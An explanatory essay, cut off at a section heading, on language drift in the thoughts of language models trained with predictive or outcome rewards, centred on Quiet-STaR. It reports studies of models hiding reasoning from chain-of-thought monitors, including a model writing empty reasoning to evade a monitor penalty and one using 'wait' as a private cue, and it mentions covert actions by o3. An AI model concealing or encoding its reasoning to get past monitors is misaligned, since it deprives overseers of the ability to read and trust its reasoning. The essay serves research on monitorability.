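# Language drift in thoughts trained only to improve prediction

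## What thoughts, predictive rewards and language drift are

Language drift is when a language model's text moves away from ordinary human language during training. The text can change in form, meaning or both. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) described it in programs that started out with natural language and were then rewarded only for success at a joint task. The programs' messages to each other could quickly stop resembling natural language.

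A thought is text that a model writes for its own use before it predicts or answers something. Researchers also call it a rationale, or a chain of thought when an answer follows. A developer can reward a model for thoughts that make the next stretch of text easier to predict, but this reward does not require the thoughts to be readable by people.

### How a model learns to write

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes both thoughts and answers by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

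The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01, and the natural logarithm of that, the log-probability of the passage, is about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the model gave the passage a higher probability.

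Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies finished examples that somebody has to write, such as a maths question with a worked solution. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make those examples more probable. If people wrote the solutions, this trains the model, token by token, to write solutions more like people do.

Reinforcement learning removes that need. The model writes something itself, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes that piece of text more or less likely in proportion. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. For a sampled text T with reward r, it changes the weights by

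step size × r × ∇ log p(T),

where ∇ log p(T) is the direction in which the log-probability of T climbs fastest.

Suppose the vocabulary contains two words, *rain* and *sun*, with one adjustable score each, and the model gives both a probability of one half. It writes *rain* and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of *rain* to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of *rain*. In a longer text, every token gets the same reward, including tokens that contributed nothing to it.

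### Predictive reward and outcome reward

A predictive reward is the amount by which a thought raises the log-probability of the text that actually follows. For example, suppose a document contains the sentence "The shop sold 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 36 in all", and the model can think just before "36". Without a thought, it gives "36" a probability of 0.1. After the thought "three twelves are 36", it gives 0.8, so the reward is log 0.8 − log 0.1, or about 2.1. If the thought had been "marn tolb" and the model had still given "36" a probability of 0.8, the reward would have been the same.

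*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on ordinary web text with a reward of this kind, but compares each thought with the average over several thoughts sampled at the same place. In this kind of training, a writer produces the thought and a reader predicts from it. The two are often the same network, in which case training changes both.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the simplest form, the model gets 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. This requires questions whose answers a program can check, whereas a predictive reward can use almost any document. The outcome reward is also a much coarser signal, because the model gets only one score for a thought that may be very long.

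Both kinds of reward score a thought only by its effect on what comes after it, and this similarity matters more for drift than their differences. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, credit them above all for the recent gains of the leading reasoning models, while Zelikman and colleagues studied predictive rewards in Mistral 7B, a model of seven billion weights. Applying findings about outcome rewards to predictive ones is therefore an inference. It is fair when the explanation depends on the fact that neither reward scores wording directly, and shakier when it depends on anything else, such as the difficulty of the task.

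### Measuring the distance from ordinary language

To say how far a model has drifted, one needs a distance between two ways of writing. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) ),

with the sum running over all words w. Let P stand for ordinary language, in which *rain* and *sun* each turn up half the time, and let Q be a trained model that writes *rain* with probability 0.9 and *sun* with 0.1. Then D(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. Two identical distributions would give zero.

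The order of P and Q matters, and swapping them gives 0.37 with the same numbers. The gap grows if the model almost stops using a word. When the probability of *sun* falls to 0.001, D(P ‖ Q) rises to about 2.8, and it keeps rising without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the swapped version can never exceed 0.69 in this example. It helps to check which order a paper uses.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, with human language as the first argument, averaged over prompts. A model has therefore drifted badly when it has almost stopped writing things that people would write. Nobody can compute the probabilities of human language, and Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed but unknown distribution. In practice, researchers often substitute a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before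 training. KL penalties keep thoughts near a reference model by subtracting a multiple of this kind of divergence from the reward.

Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift covers the thought and the answer together, so a model that answers better than people do has drifted by this measure even if its prose has not changed. Most people use the word more narrowly.

### Four things called drift

A single number for distance also hides what has changed, and people use "drift" for at least four rather different changes.

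The mildest form of language drift is clipping, which drops grammar but keeps the meaning, much as lecture notes do. For example, the line "Now final code steps:" appeared in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it.

Language mixing is a switch between human languages within one thought. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows a model that reasons in English, changes to Chinese to note that it must now count the multiples of 60 between 1 and 100, and goes back to English. A reader who knows both languages can still follow the whole thought. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is always drift in their sense, because bilingual people do it too.

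Familiar words with changed meanings are harder to spot. Sullivan and Koller gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, a problem about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. After training on outcome rewards, the model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount and answered $70, which is the correct price of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a shift in reference, in which "the cost of the dog" now means the cost of the grooming. They may be right, but it could also be a weak model's careless phrasing, which didn't affect the arithmetic. Telling these apart would take repeated uses of the phrase in the new sense, not a single example.

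Finally, some strings don't belong to any language. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a line from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 that surfaced in research by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Every word is English, but the line stops being grammatical after the third word, and the rest has no obvious translation.

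A distance measure detects some of these changes better than others. A reference model gives the o3 string a very low probability and a clipped note a somewhat low one. But "The total cost of the dog is $100" is a fluent sentence, so a measure based only on the text's probability will tend not to flag it. The drift that is hardest for a human reader to notice is therefore also hard to detect automatically.

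### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow a thought. Sullivan and Koller test it by giving outside models part of a thought, without the question, and counting how often those models reach the original model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a step of reasoning faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output. They require that the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) encode the step's content and that this encoding helps cause the answer.

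Thoughts can be legible or faithful without being both. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a fluent justification that played no part in reaching it, which would be legible but unfaithful. It might also rely on a private shorthand that nobody else can follow, which would be faithful but illegible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the rationales current techniques produce can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

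Faithfulness is also much harder to establish, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 200 tasks about security flaws in code, and trained simple classifiers to tell from its activations whether its thought contained a given reasoning step, such as naming a vulnerability. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, and the activations came from a pass in which the model reread its own reasoning, so they may show only that it had read the words. When Li and colleagues flattened the activations along the direction that one classifier relied on, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they flattened random directions. This is some evidence that the direction plays a causal role, at the edge of statistical significance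 (p = 0.051).

The same study shows that readability alone can be of little use. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the security analyses, and gave the jury the code, the thought, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always picking the most common grade would have matched it in 53%. In one case DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. This is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The human graders caught the error, so the text could be followed, but all three models in the jury accepted the claim.

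### Who reads the thoughts

Readability matters because people and other models monitor thoughts for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training and behavioural tests. It reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's models is currently generally easy to interpret and monitor.

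The page also reports a test of whether models can disguise their reasoning. OpenAI asked 13 reasoning models to write their thoughts under odd constraints, such as using only lowercase or avoiding certain keywords, across more than 13,000 tasks. Compliance rates among the frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. These low rates are reassuring about deliberate concealment but less informative about drift, which requires neither intention nor the ability to follow instructions. One open model's ability to control its thoughts fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, but that decline would not keep its wording close to English.

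Monitoring can work well when the text is readable. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments in which models could use a clue to reach an answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use. Models most need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so monitors may also have the most to read on those tasks.

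Safety research has come to depend on readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, and that these results rely on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. The "disclaim disclaim" line also came from o3.

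## What a predictive reward leaves unconstrained

How much freedom a predictive reward leaves is easiest to see from its formula. Let c be the text so far, T the thought and x the text that actually follows. Training with a predictive reward pushes up

J = E[ log p(x | c, T) ],

where E is the average over many documents and over the thoughts that the model samples. Zelikman and colleagues state the aim of Quiet-STaR in nearly this form. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the log-probability of x without any thought, but every thought at the same place faces the same baseline, so it doesn't change which thought comes out ahead. Nothing in J measures how probable T would be as a piece of English.

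### The relabelling argument

Suppose that for the sentence about the shop that sold 3 boxes of 12 pencils, the writer produces "three twelves are 36" 70% of the time and "about forty" 30% of the time. The reader gives the true continuation, "36", a probability of 0.8 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second. The average log-probability is 0.7 · log 0.8 + 0.3 · log 0.1, or about −0.85.

Suppose the writer now produces "marn tolb" wherever it used to produce "three twelves are 36", and "vesk" in place of "about forty". Suppose the reader also changes, so that it predicts from the new words exactly what it used to predict from the English. Both terms of the sum are unchanged, so it still comes to −0.85.

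This works for any number of thoughts. Let w(T | c) be the probability that the writer produces T, and r(x | c, T) the probability that the reader then gives to x. Let f be a rule that assigns every thought a code word, with no two thoughts sharing one. If the new writer w′ produces f(T) as often as the old one produced T, and the new reader r′ decodes it, then

Σ w′(f(T) | c) · log r′(x | c, f(T)) = Σ w(T | c) · log r(x | c, T),

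with both sums running over all thoughts. The two sides agree term by term, so a predictive reward cannot rank English above the code. An outcome reward has the same blind spot, since one can replace log r with the probability of a correct answer, and Sullivan and Koller rely on a similar freedom in their proof that outcome rewards permit unlimited drift.

A code for thoughts has to keep different thoughts distinct, because a reader cannot recover a distinction that the writer has dropped. The reader also has to be able to learn to decode it. A network can easily learn a word-for-word substitution, but a random lookup table over every possible sentence would need more memory than any network has. The reward therefore leaves open the choice among the codes a network can manage, and there are still an enormous number of them.

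### Neutral drift and selection

The relabelling argument covers the case where a private code and ordinary language earn the same reward, so thoughts can drift from one to the other. A private code can also earn a higher reward, and drift then needs a different explanation.

Suppose the model samples two thoughts at the same place, an English phrase and a private abbreviation. Each thought's reward is the log-probability of the continuation given that thought, minus the average for the two thoughts. The continuation has probability 0.90 after the English phrase and 0.95 after the abbreviation, so the log-probabilities are −0.105 and −0.051, and their average is −0.078. The English phrase therefore gets a reward of about −0.027 and the abbreviation about +0.027.

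These rewards are small, but they always favor the abbreviation. If the two thoughts start out equally likely, one REINFORCE update with a step size of 1 raises the abbreviation's probability from 50% to about 51.4%. If every comparison is between these two thoughts, the abbreviation reaches 90% after 41 updates. The odd text spreads through selection because it predicts better.

If both thoughts give the continuation a probability of 0.90, both rewards are zero, and training does not directly favor either thought. The wording can still change as a side effect of other updates. All the tokens in a thought share one reward, so an odd word that happens to sit next to a good calculation becomes more likely along with it. The same word becomes less likely when it sits next to a mistake in another thought. These changes cancel on average, but nothing pulls the wording back to where it started.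 Suppose each one moves the gap between the two thoughts' scores by 0.01, up or down at random. After 10,000 updates the typical gap is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is enough to turn an even split into 73 to 27. A steady push of 0.01 in one direction would produce a gap of 100 over the same period. This undirected movement is called neutral drift, and it is much slower than selection.

The most obvious source of selection against fluent English is a limit on length. A thought of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can in principle carry about 240 bits of information. Fluent English carries far less because grammar and habit make the next word largely predictable. If an English writer in effect chooses among 20 equally likely tokens at each step, 16 tokens carry about 69 bits. A code that drops the predictable parts can fit more information into the same number of tokens.

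In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) show how far a model's reasoning can depart from ordinary language with little loss in performance. They gave language models a reserved set of new tokens and let them reason only in those. In one illustration, 13 of these tokens replace an eight-step solution to a problem about a car journey, and the answer, 120 km, stays the same. Across tests of mathematics, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts, the models did about as well as with written reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. A penalty or cap on length therefore favours something other than ordinary prose. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would leave English by itself, since Ramji and colleagues blocked every ordinary word during the thought.

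### Why thoughts start in English and tend to stay there

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model has produced, and a pretrained model produces mostly ordinary language. If a private string has a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples ten million thoughts has about a 1% chance of producing it. This dependence on what the pretrained model tends to write is starting-point inertia.

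Drawing the string once would not help much either, because the reader does not yet know the code. The table gives made-up probabilities for the true continuation when the writer and reader each use English or a code.

| | Reader expects English | Reader expects the code |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses English | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Writer uses the code | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two matching combinations are equally good, as the relabelling argument implies. But if the writer or the reader switches alone, the log-probability falls from −0.11 to −2.30, and training will push whichever one switched back. Adopting a whole new language would require both to change at once, so gradual change is much more likely. For example, shortening "the total is 36" to "tot 36" lowers the log-probability by almost nothing, because the reader learned both forms in pretraining. The next shortening then lowers it just as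 little.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) prove a theorem that makes the role of the starting point precise. They model thoughts as actions that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, and ask when training will select them. In their idealised setting, a round of improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the agent, with its current behaviour, would earn more reward after having that thought. Training cannot select a thought based on what the agent might later learn to do with it.

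Language models often satisfy this condition before any such training. Hanna and Corrado had 11 models add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out in the prompt. The partial sums helped every model, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 5% to 96%. Ordinary written working therefore starts with a large advantage over any code the model would have to learn to read.

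In another of their experiments, an agent on a five-by-five grid first learned by imitation to associate the symbol A with walking to the lower right corner and B with walking to the upper left. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. Swapping the two symbols would have earned the same reward if the agent had also swapped its responses to them, but the symbols kept their original meanings. Agents that skipped the imitation stage did not learn the task, with or without symbols. This is a toy world with a very small vocabulary, but the same logic should hold wherever an agent already has a useful response to a symbol before reward training begins.

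The recipe of Ramji and colleagues also supports this, because even a code that developers impose on purpose seems to need supervised training before reinforcement learning. New tokens mean nothing to a model at first, so reinforcement learning has nothing to work with. Ramji and colleagues therefore began with supervised training in which the model saw a written solution while processing the new tokens but had to produce its answer from the question and those tokens alone. They then trained the model to write the tokens without seeing a solution, and repeated both steps before starting reinforcement learning.

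Continuing to train the same weights on ordinary text may also limit drift. Zelikman and colleagues keep a normal next-word objective alongside the reward for thoughts, so the network still learns to predict web pages in plain language. This should prevent it from forgetting English, but it protects the thoughts less. A special marker opens each thought, and the network can learn to treat what follows differently, much as it can write French in one document and English in the next. The method has no explicit term for readability, and Zelikman and colleagues expect the thoughts to be "at least partially understandable" because they come from a network that models language.

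### One network as writer and reader

The table treats the writer and reader as separate. When they share one set of weights, an update that makes a thought more likely also changes how the network responds to that thought, and an update that improves its predictions from a thought also changes what it writes next. A small shift in the use of a word can therefore take hold in writing and reading together. This co-adaptation could move a network from one matching combination to the other without a large loss on the way. Experiments with two separate agents produce a similar loop, though each agent has to adjust to the other's changes.

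Co-adaptation can also stop a network from learning to use its thoughts at all. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the usefulness of a thought depends on a mapping from thoughts to predictions, which the network learns from the thoughts themselves. In their system, a small component called the mixing head sets how much a thought can change the prediction. If the mixing head gives thoughts a weight of zero, even a thought that would allow a perfect prediction gets no credit. Zelikman and colleagues also tried separate output layers for thinking and predicting, and found every version too unstable to learn. In general, they saw more instability when the route from thought to prediction was more complicated.

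Co-adaptation also makes it harder to tell afterward why a thought looks strange. Suppose a researcher replaces an odd string with its plain English equivalent and the model's predictions get worse. This shows that the model now uses the string, but it does not show that the string was better than English when it first spread. A model that has adapted to the string will predict worse without it even if the string first spread by neutral drift. To show selection, the researcher would have to compare the string with English when the change began.

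### Thoughts that are empty or ignored

Thoughts can also lose their content. When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and made the model rely only on its predictions after a thought, it quickly learned to ignore the thoughts, and the training brought no gain on other tasks. Once the model ignores a thought, any thought at that position earns the same reward, so the reward no longer constrains its wording.

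An empty thought can still be useful. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, runs a stack of layers at every token, and the computation at each token can use results from earlier ones. An extra token therefore adds computation even if it is only a dot. Researchers call such tokens filler tokens. A pause token is similar, but it is a special token that the model learns to use as a delay.

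In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether dots could replace a written chain of thought. They trained a small transformer with 34 million weights on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the model must say whether a list contains three groups of digits that add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the question and the answer, but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. The dots help because the model can add up a different pair of groups at each dot, and a later layer can check all the pairs against the list at once.

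Teaching a network to use the dots was difficult. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in worked examples whose steps did not depend on one another. Examples in which each step built on the last, as in most human reasoning, did not teach the network to use them. The paper also cites earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks.

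Zelikman and colleagues compare Quiet-STaR with work by Goyal and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to use a pause token. The pause token raised the model's score on a common-sense test from 26.9% to 28.8% but lowered its score on school maths. Quiet-STaR gained 10.9 points on the same common-sense test. The models and training differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the words in Quiet-STaR's thoughts did more than add computing time.

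Filler also has limits in principle. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For an idealised type of transformer, the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. A written chain needs only about as many tokens as the string has digits, because it can keep a running tally. So on tasks with many dependent steps, the tokens have to carry information, but they don't have to be readable, since the tally could just as well use "marn" for odd and "tolb" for even.

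*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without any training for it, unlike the older models behind the early negative results. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. The filler tokens held part of the calculation. Brauer and colleagues could recover intermediate values from the models' activations at those tokens with 82–94% accuracy. When they copied the internal state at those tokens from one question into the run for another, DeepSeek V3 gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases on a simple addition task.

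Not every model benefits. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models with the numbers from 1 to 100 placed before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. The best kind of filler also varied by model. Extra calculation may not account for all of the gain. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from using information from the question, so the model cannot have used those tokens to work on the problem.

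The same study contains something close to neutral drift in a large model. Baherwani and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B, an open model, examples with many kinds of filler, then trained it on multiplication with an outcome reward. They applied the reward signal only to the answer tokens, so training never directly reinforced any choice of filler. Within about 30 steps, the model still settled on words from the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Its filler changed because training on the answers changed the weights that produce both. Using filler raised accuracy by only about one percentage point when any of eight attempts could count, and training produced no filler benefit that lasted at test time. The chosen words may have had a small advantage, but such a strong preference with so little gain looks more like a side effect of training than the result of selection.

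### What the relabelling argument does not show

The relabelling argument shows that a finished model with a private code could get as much reward as one that thinks in English, but not that training will lead from English to the code. Sullivan and Koller similarly argue that outcome rewards permit drift without causing it, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started unless the task calls for new behaviour.

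Baherwani and colleagues tried to train a model to hide its reasoning. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths questions at once and rewarded the answer to the second, with penalties meant to make the model hide its work on that question inside its reasoning about the other. The model never did this, and instead found an easier way to earn the reward. When a monitor penalised any visible mention of the second question, for example, the model wrote empty reasoning and still answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. The questions were probably too easy for the model to need coded reasoning.

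In one variant the model did develop a private signal. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded correct answers but subtracted the probability that the untrained version of the model would reach the same answer from the same reasoning. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong one. The untrained model followed the argument to its wrong conclusion, while the trained model took "wait" as a cue to return to its earlier answer. The trained model had produced the disagreement that the reward favored by changing how it used one familiar word, and every sentence was still ordinary English.

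## The thoughts that Quiet-STaR and its successors produce

Quiet-STaR is the obvious place to look for language drift under a predictive reward. Zelikman and colleagues trained its thoughts on ordinary web pages, added no term to keep them readable, and published a few of them. Other researchers have since changed the reward, the length of the thoughts or the starting model. Most of the published thoughts are readable, but hardly anyone has checked the unpublished ones.

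### How Quiet-STaR trains a thought

Training starts from Mistral 7B and inserts a short thought after every token of a web page. The thoughts have a fixed length, usually 8 to 16 tokens, so many of them break off in mid-sentence. At each place the model samples at least two thoughts, and each one gets the reward

R = log p(x | c, T) − log p̄(x | c).

As before, c is the text so far, T is the thought, and x is the text that follows, here the next few tokens. The probability p blends the model's predictions with and without the thought, and p̄ is the average of p over the thoughts sampled at that position. By the relabelling argument, nothing in this formula favours English. Anything that keeps the thoughts close to ordinary language must therefore come from the rest of the training recipe, which Zelikman and colleagues designed mostly for stability.

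The mixing head, which sets how far a thought can change the prediction, slows drift at first. Suppose the true next token has a probability of 0.8 after one thought and 0.4 after another. If the predictions after the thoughts counted in full, the two log-probabilities would differ by 0.69. If the mixing head gives thoughts a weight of one tenth, the difference shrinks to roughly 0.07, and training favors the first thought less strongly. Zelikman and colleagues added the head because thoughts initially harm a pretrained model's predictions. The head can learn to give thoughts more weight, so its effect on drift may not last.

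Discarding negative rewards probably helps too. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they reinforced only the thoughts that did better than average, though they note that this may introduce some bias. Repeated penalties could push the probability of an ordinary phrase towards zero, the kind of change that Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift weights most heavily. Without penalties, an ordinary phrase becomes less likely only when training reinforces something else in its place.

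The ordinary prediction loss helps the network stay fluent in English, but it also applies to predictions made after a thought, so it trains the network to use whatever thoughts it produces. If the network began to abbreviate its thoughts, this loss would help it learn to interpret them.

The two markers that open and close a thought start with the embedding of the em dash, the list of numbers that represents that token inside the network. People often use a dash to introduce an aside, so from the first step the model tends to continue with something like an aside in ordinary prose. This affects only the starting point of the thoughts, and training then adjusts the markers. Zelikman and colleagues multiply the gradients by 100 so that the markers change faster.

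The training was short, which may matter more than any of these choices. The learning rate is 0.000001, and AdamW, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, typically moves each weight by no more than about that much per step. According to Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Quiet-STaR's gain on the common-sense test came after only 0.2 million tokens of training. At eight passages of 256 tokens per step, that is about 100 steps, which means few weights can have moved by much more than 0.0001. Zelikman and colleagues multiply the reward term by a million, but AdamW rescales gradients, so this changes the balance between the reward and the prediction loss, not the size of the steps.

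A 100-step run also samples only about 410,000 thoughts, at two per token, so a very rare private string would probably never appear. Readable thoughts after 100 steps are therefore weak evidence about what 10,000 steps would produce.

### What the published thoughts look like

In one published example, the model generates a thought while processing a web page about magnesium and nitrogen, after the words "magnesium nitride can be". The thought begins with a stray "1 --," then continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is" and reaches its token limit after "Mg + N₂ →". The page's next words are "formed by heating the metal".

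Apart from its first few characters, this thought is grammatical English with chemical notation. It ends abruptly because of the fixed length, not because of drift. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that recalling the starting material helped the model predict a procedure that begins with heating magnesium. They may be right, but the thought never mentions heat. It contains "forms", and the next word in the text is "formed", so it may have helped simply by making that verb more likely.

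Another sample comes from a page about proving that two sets are equal. After "The first of these tends to", the model thinks "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the page continues "trickiest for students". This thought is easy to follow because it paraphrases what comes next. Zelikman and colleagues remark that the most useful thoughts sometimes appear to be near-continuations like this one. Both samples contain a dash, which may come from the em-dash starting point, though two examples can't establish that.

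When a thought nearly continues the text, the model may be guessing the next word in its thought and then copying the guess. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who developed a rival method called Reinforcement Pre-Training, claim that Quiet-STaR's kind of reward tends to allow this shortcut, which could harm the model. They make this claim while discussing related work and do not report an experiment on it.

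Training could reinforce this shortcut even if it makes prediction worse on average. Suppose the model gives the true next word a probability of 0.5 without thinking. With thinking, each thought is a guess at that word and is right half the time. The model then gives the true word a probability of 0.9 after a right guess and 0.1 after a wrong one. The average log-probability falls from log 0.5, or about −0.69, to (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2, or about −1.20. Yet if the model samples one right guess and one wrong one at the same place, the mean probability p̄ is 0.5, and the right guess gets a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about +0.59. The wrong guess would get about −1.61, but Quiet-STaR discards negative rewards, so training would reinforce guessing.

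The mixing head and the prediction loss should reduce how much the reader relies on such guesses, so the problem may be smaller in practice. A thought made of likely next words will usually be good English because the page is good English, so it would pass a fluency test even though it contains no reasoning.

Scoring thoughts on more than one future token makes the shortcut less attractive. Zelikman and colleagues did this so that the reward would depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows. Compared with scoring on a single token, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 3.1 points on the common-sense test. With 12-token thoughts, scoring on more than two tokens brought no further gain. But the thoughts looked more coherent to Zelikman and colleagues when scored on more tokens, and they concluded that the quality of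 the thoughts should be evaluated separately. If their impression is right, changing a predictive reward can affect how readable the thoughts are without affecting benchmark scores.

### Why the samples are weak evidence

Zelikman and colleagues chose the samples from thoughts that had helped the model predict the text. This is a sensible way to illustrate the method, but most thoughts don't help. Their plot of the effect across all tokens shows that thinking greatly improved predictions for a small fraction of hard tokens and made no difference for most tokens. For example, a thought can do little to improve the prediction of "ing" after "the person is run-".

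Where every thought earns nearly the same reward, there is little selection on the wording, and it can change by neutral drift. If drift had begun, it might well have appeared there first, but the published samples come from the places where the reward constrained the thoughts most.

Zelikman and colleagues did not measure legibility. With little compute, they could have sampled a few hundred thoughts at random before and after training and compared the probabilities that the untrained Mistral 7B assigns to them. This would have missed changes in meaning, but it would have caught strings like "disclaim disclaim".

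The later decline in benchmark scores could be a sign of drift. Several of Quiet-STaR's accuracy curves rise and then fall, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the roles of the thought tokens may change over time, since the training never rewards performance on those benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues trained Quiet-STaR for 150 steps, accuracy on GSM8K also peaked, around step 100, and then declined. This suggestion fits co-adaptation, in which the writer and reader adapt to each other in ways that suit web pages better than test questions. But further training on web pages can also lower test performance without any change in the thoughts. Neither group compares thoughts from before and after the peak, which would be the obvious way to check for drift.

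The trained model's visible text is another clue. Zelikman and colleagues sampled five worked solutions to one GSM8K problem from each of three models. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Plain Mistral 7B reached the correct answer, $18, once, as did a version trained on the same web text without thoughts. The Quiet-STaR model reached it four times, and in its other attempt it wrote "16 - 3 - 4" in the same sentence six times without working it out.

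The style also changed, arguably toward more predictable text. The Quiet-STaR model wrote short, flat statements such as "This is the total number of eggs", while the other two rambled. All of the text is easy to read, and Zelikman and colleagues call the Quiet-STaR model's output more structured and coherent. One problem is far too little evidence to show how general the change is.

### Fast Quiet-STaR and the limit on length

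Huang and colleagues kept Quiet-STaR's reward, mixing head and prediction loss, but cut the length of the thoughts in stages. They trained with 16 thought tokens for 100 steps, then with 12 and with 8 for 50 steps each. A Mistral 7B model trained directly with 8 thought tokens averaged 34.5% over four benchmarks, up from 32.0% before this training. The model that reached 8 tokens by stages averaged 41.7%, higher than ordinary Quiet-STaR with 16. Running the stages in reverse, from 8 tokens up to 16, did not help.

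They printed thoughts from both 8-token models on a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white.

| Place in the text | Trained in stages | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| after "half" | 1/2. | 1 1 |
| after "fiber" | 1 bolt. How | 1 1/ |
| after "Answer:" | 2 + 1 | Q: The |

The thoughts in the middle column are clipped but make sense. "1 bolt" is the correct amount of white fibre, "How" is the next word of the question, and "2 + 1" is the sum that gives the answer. A limit on length favours dropping predictable words in this way. A person reading the problem alongside the thoughts can follow them easily, but "2 + 1" on its own would mean nothing. Quiet-STaR's thoughts don't need to make sense on their own because the reader always gets the original text too, whereas in Markovian training the reader gets only the thought.

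Huang and colleagues call the directly trained model's thoughts "relatively unstructured" and take them as a sign that it had not properly learned to think in this way. This is a reasonable reading, and it differs from drift towards a private code. "1 1" could be an efficient abbreviation, but the model that wrote it did much worse than the one that wrote "1/2.", so it looks more like a thought with little content. The more accurate model also wrote the more readable thoughts, but this comparison rests on one problem and on places in the text that Huang and colleagues picked as most informative for the answer, and they did not measure readability.

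Huang and colleagues then removed the thoughts. They started a new model from the 8-token one and rewarded it for predicting the next token of a page, without thinking, better than the 8-token model did after thinking. The new model averaged 41.0% on the four benchmarks, 0.7 points below the 8-token model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the other model they tested, the version without thoughts scored slightly higher, 54.4% against 53.5%. They conclude that the network had absorbed the reasoning into its internal computation, though the extra rounds of training may also account for some of the gain. The model without thoughts produced its first token in about a tenth of the time, so a developer who cares about speed would have a strong reason to drop the thoughts, but nobody could then read the model's reasoning.

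### RLP and the comparison with not thinking

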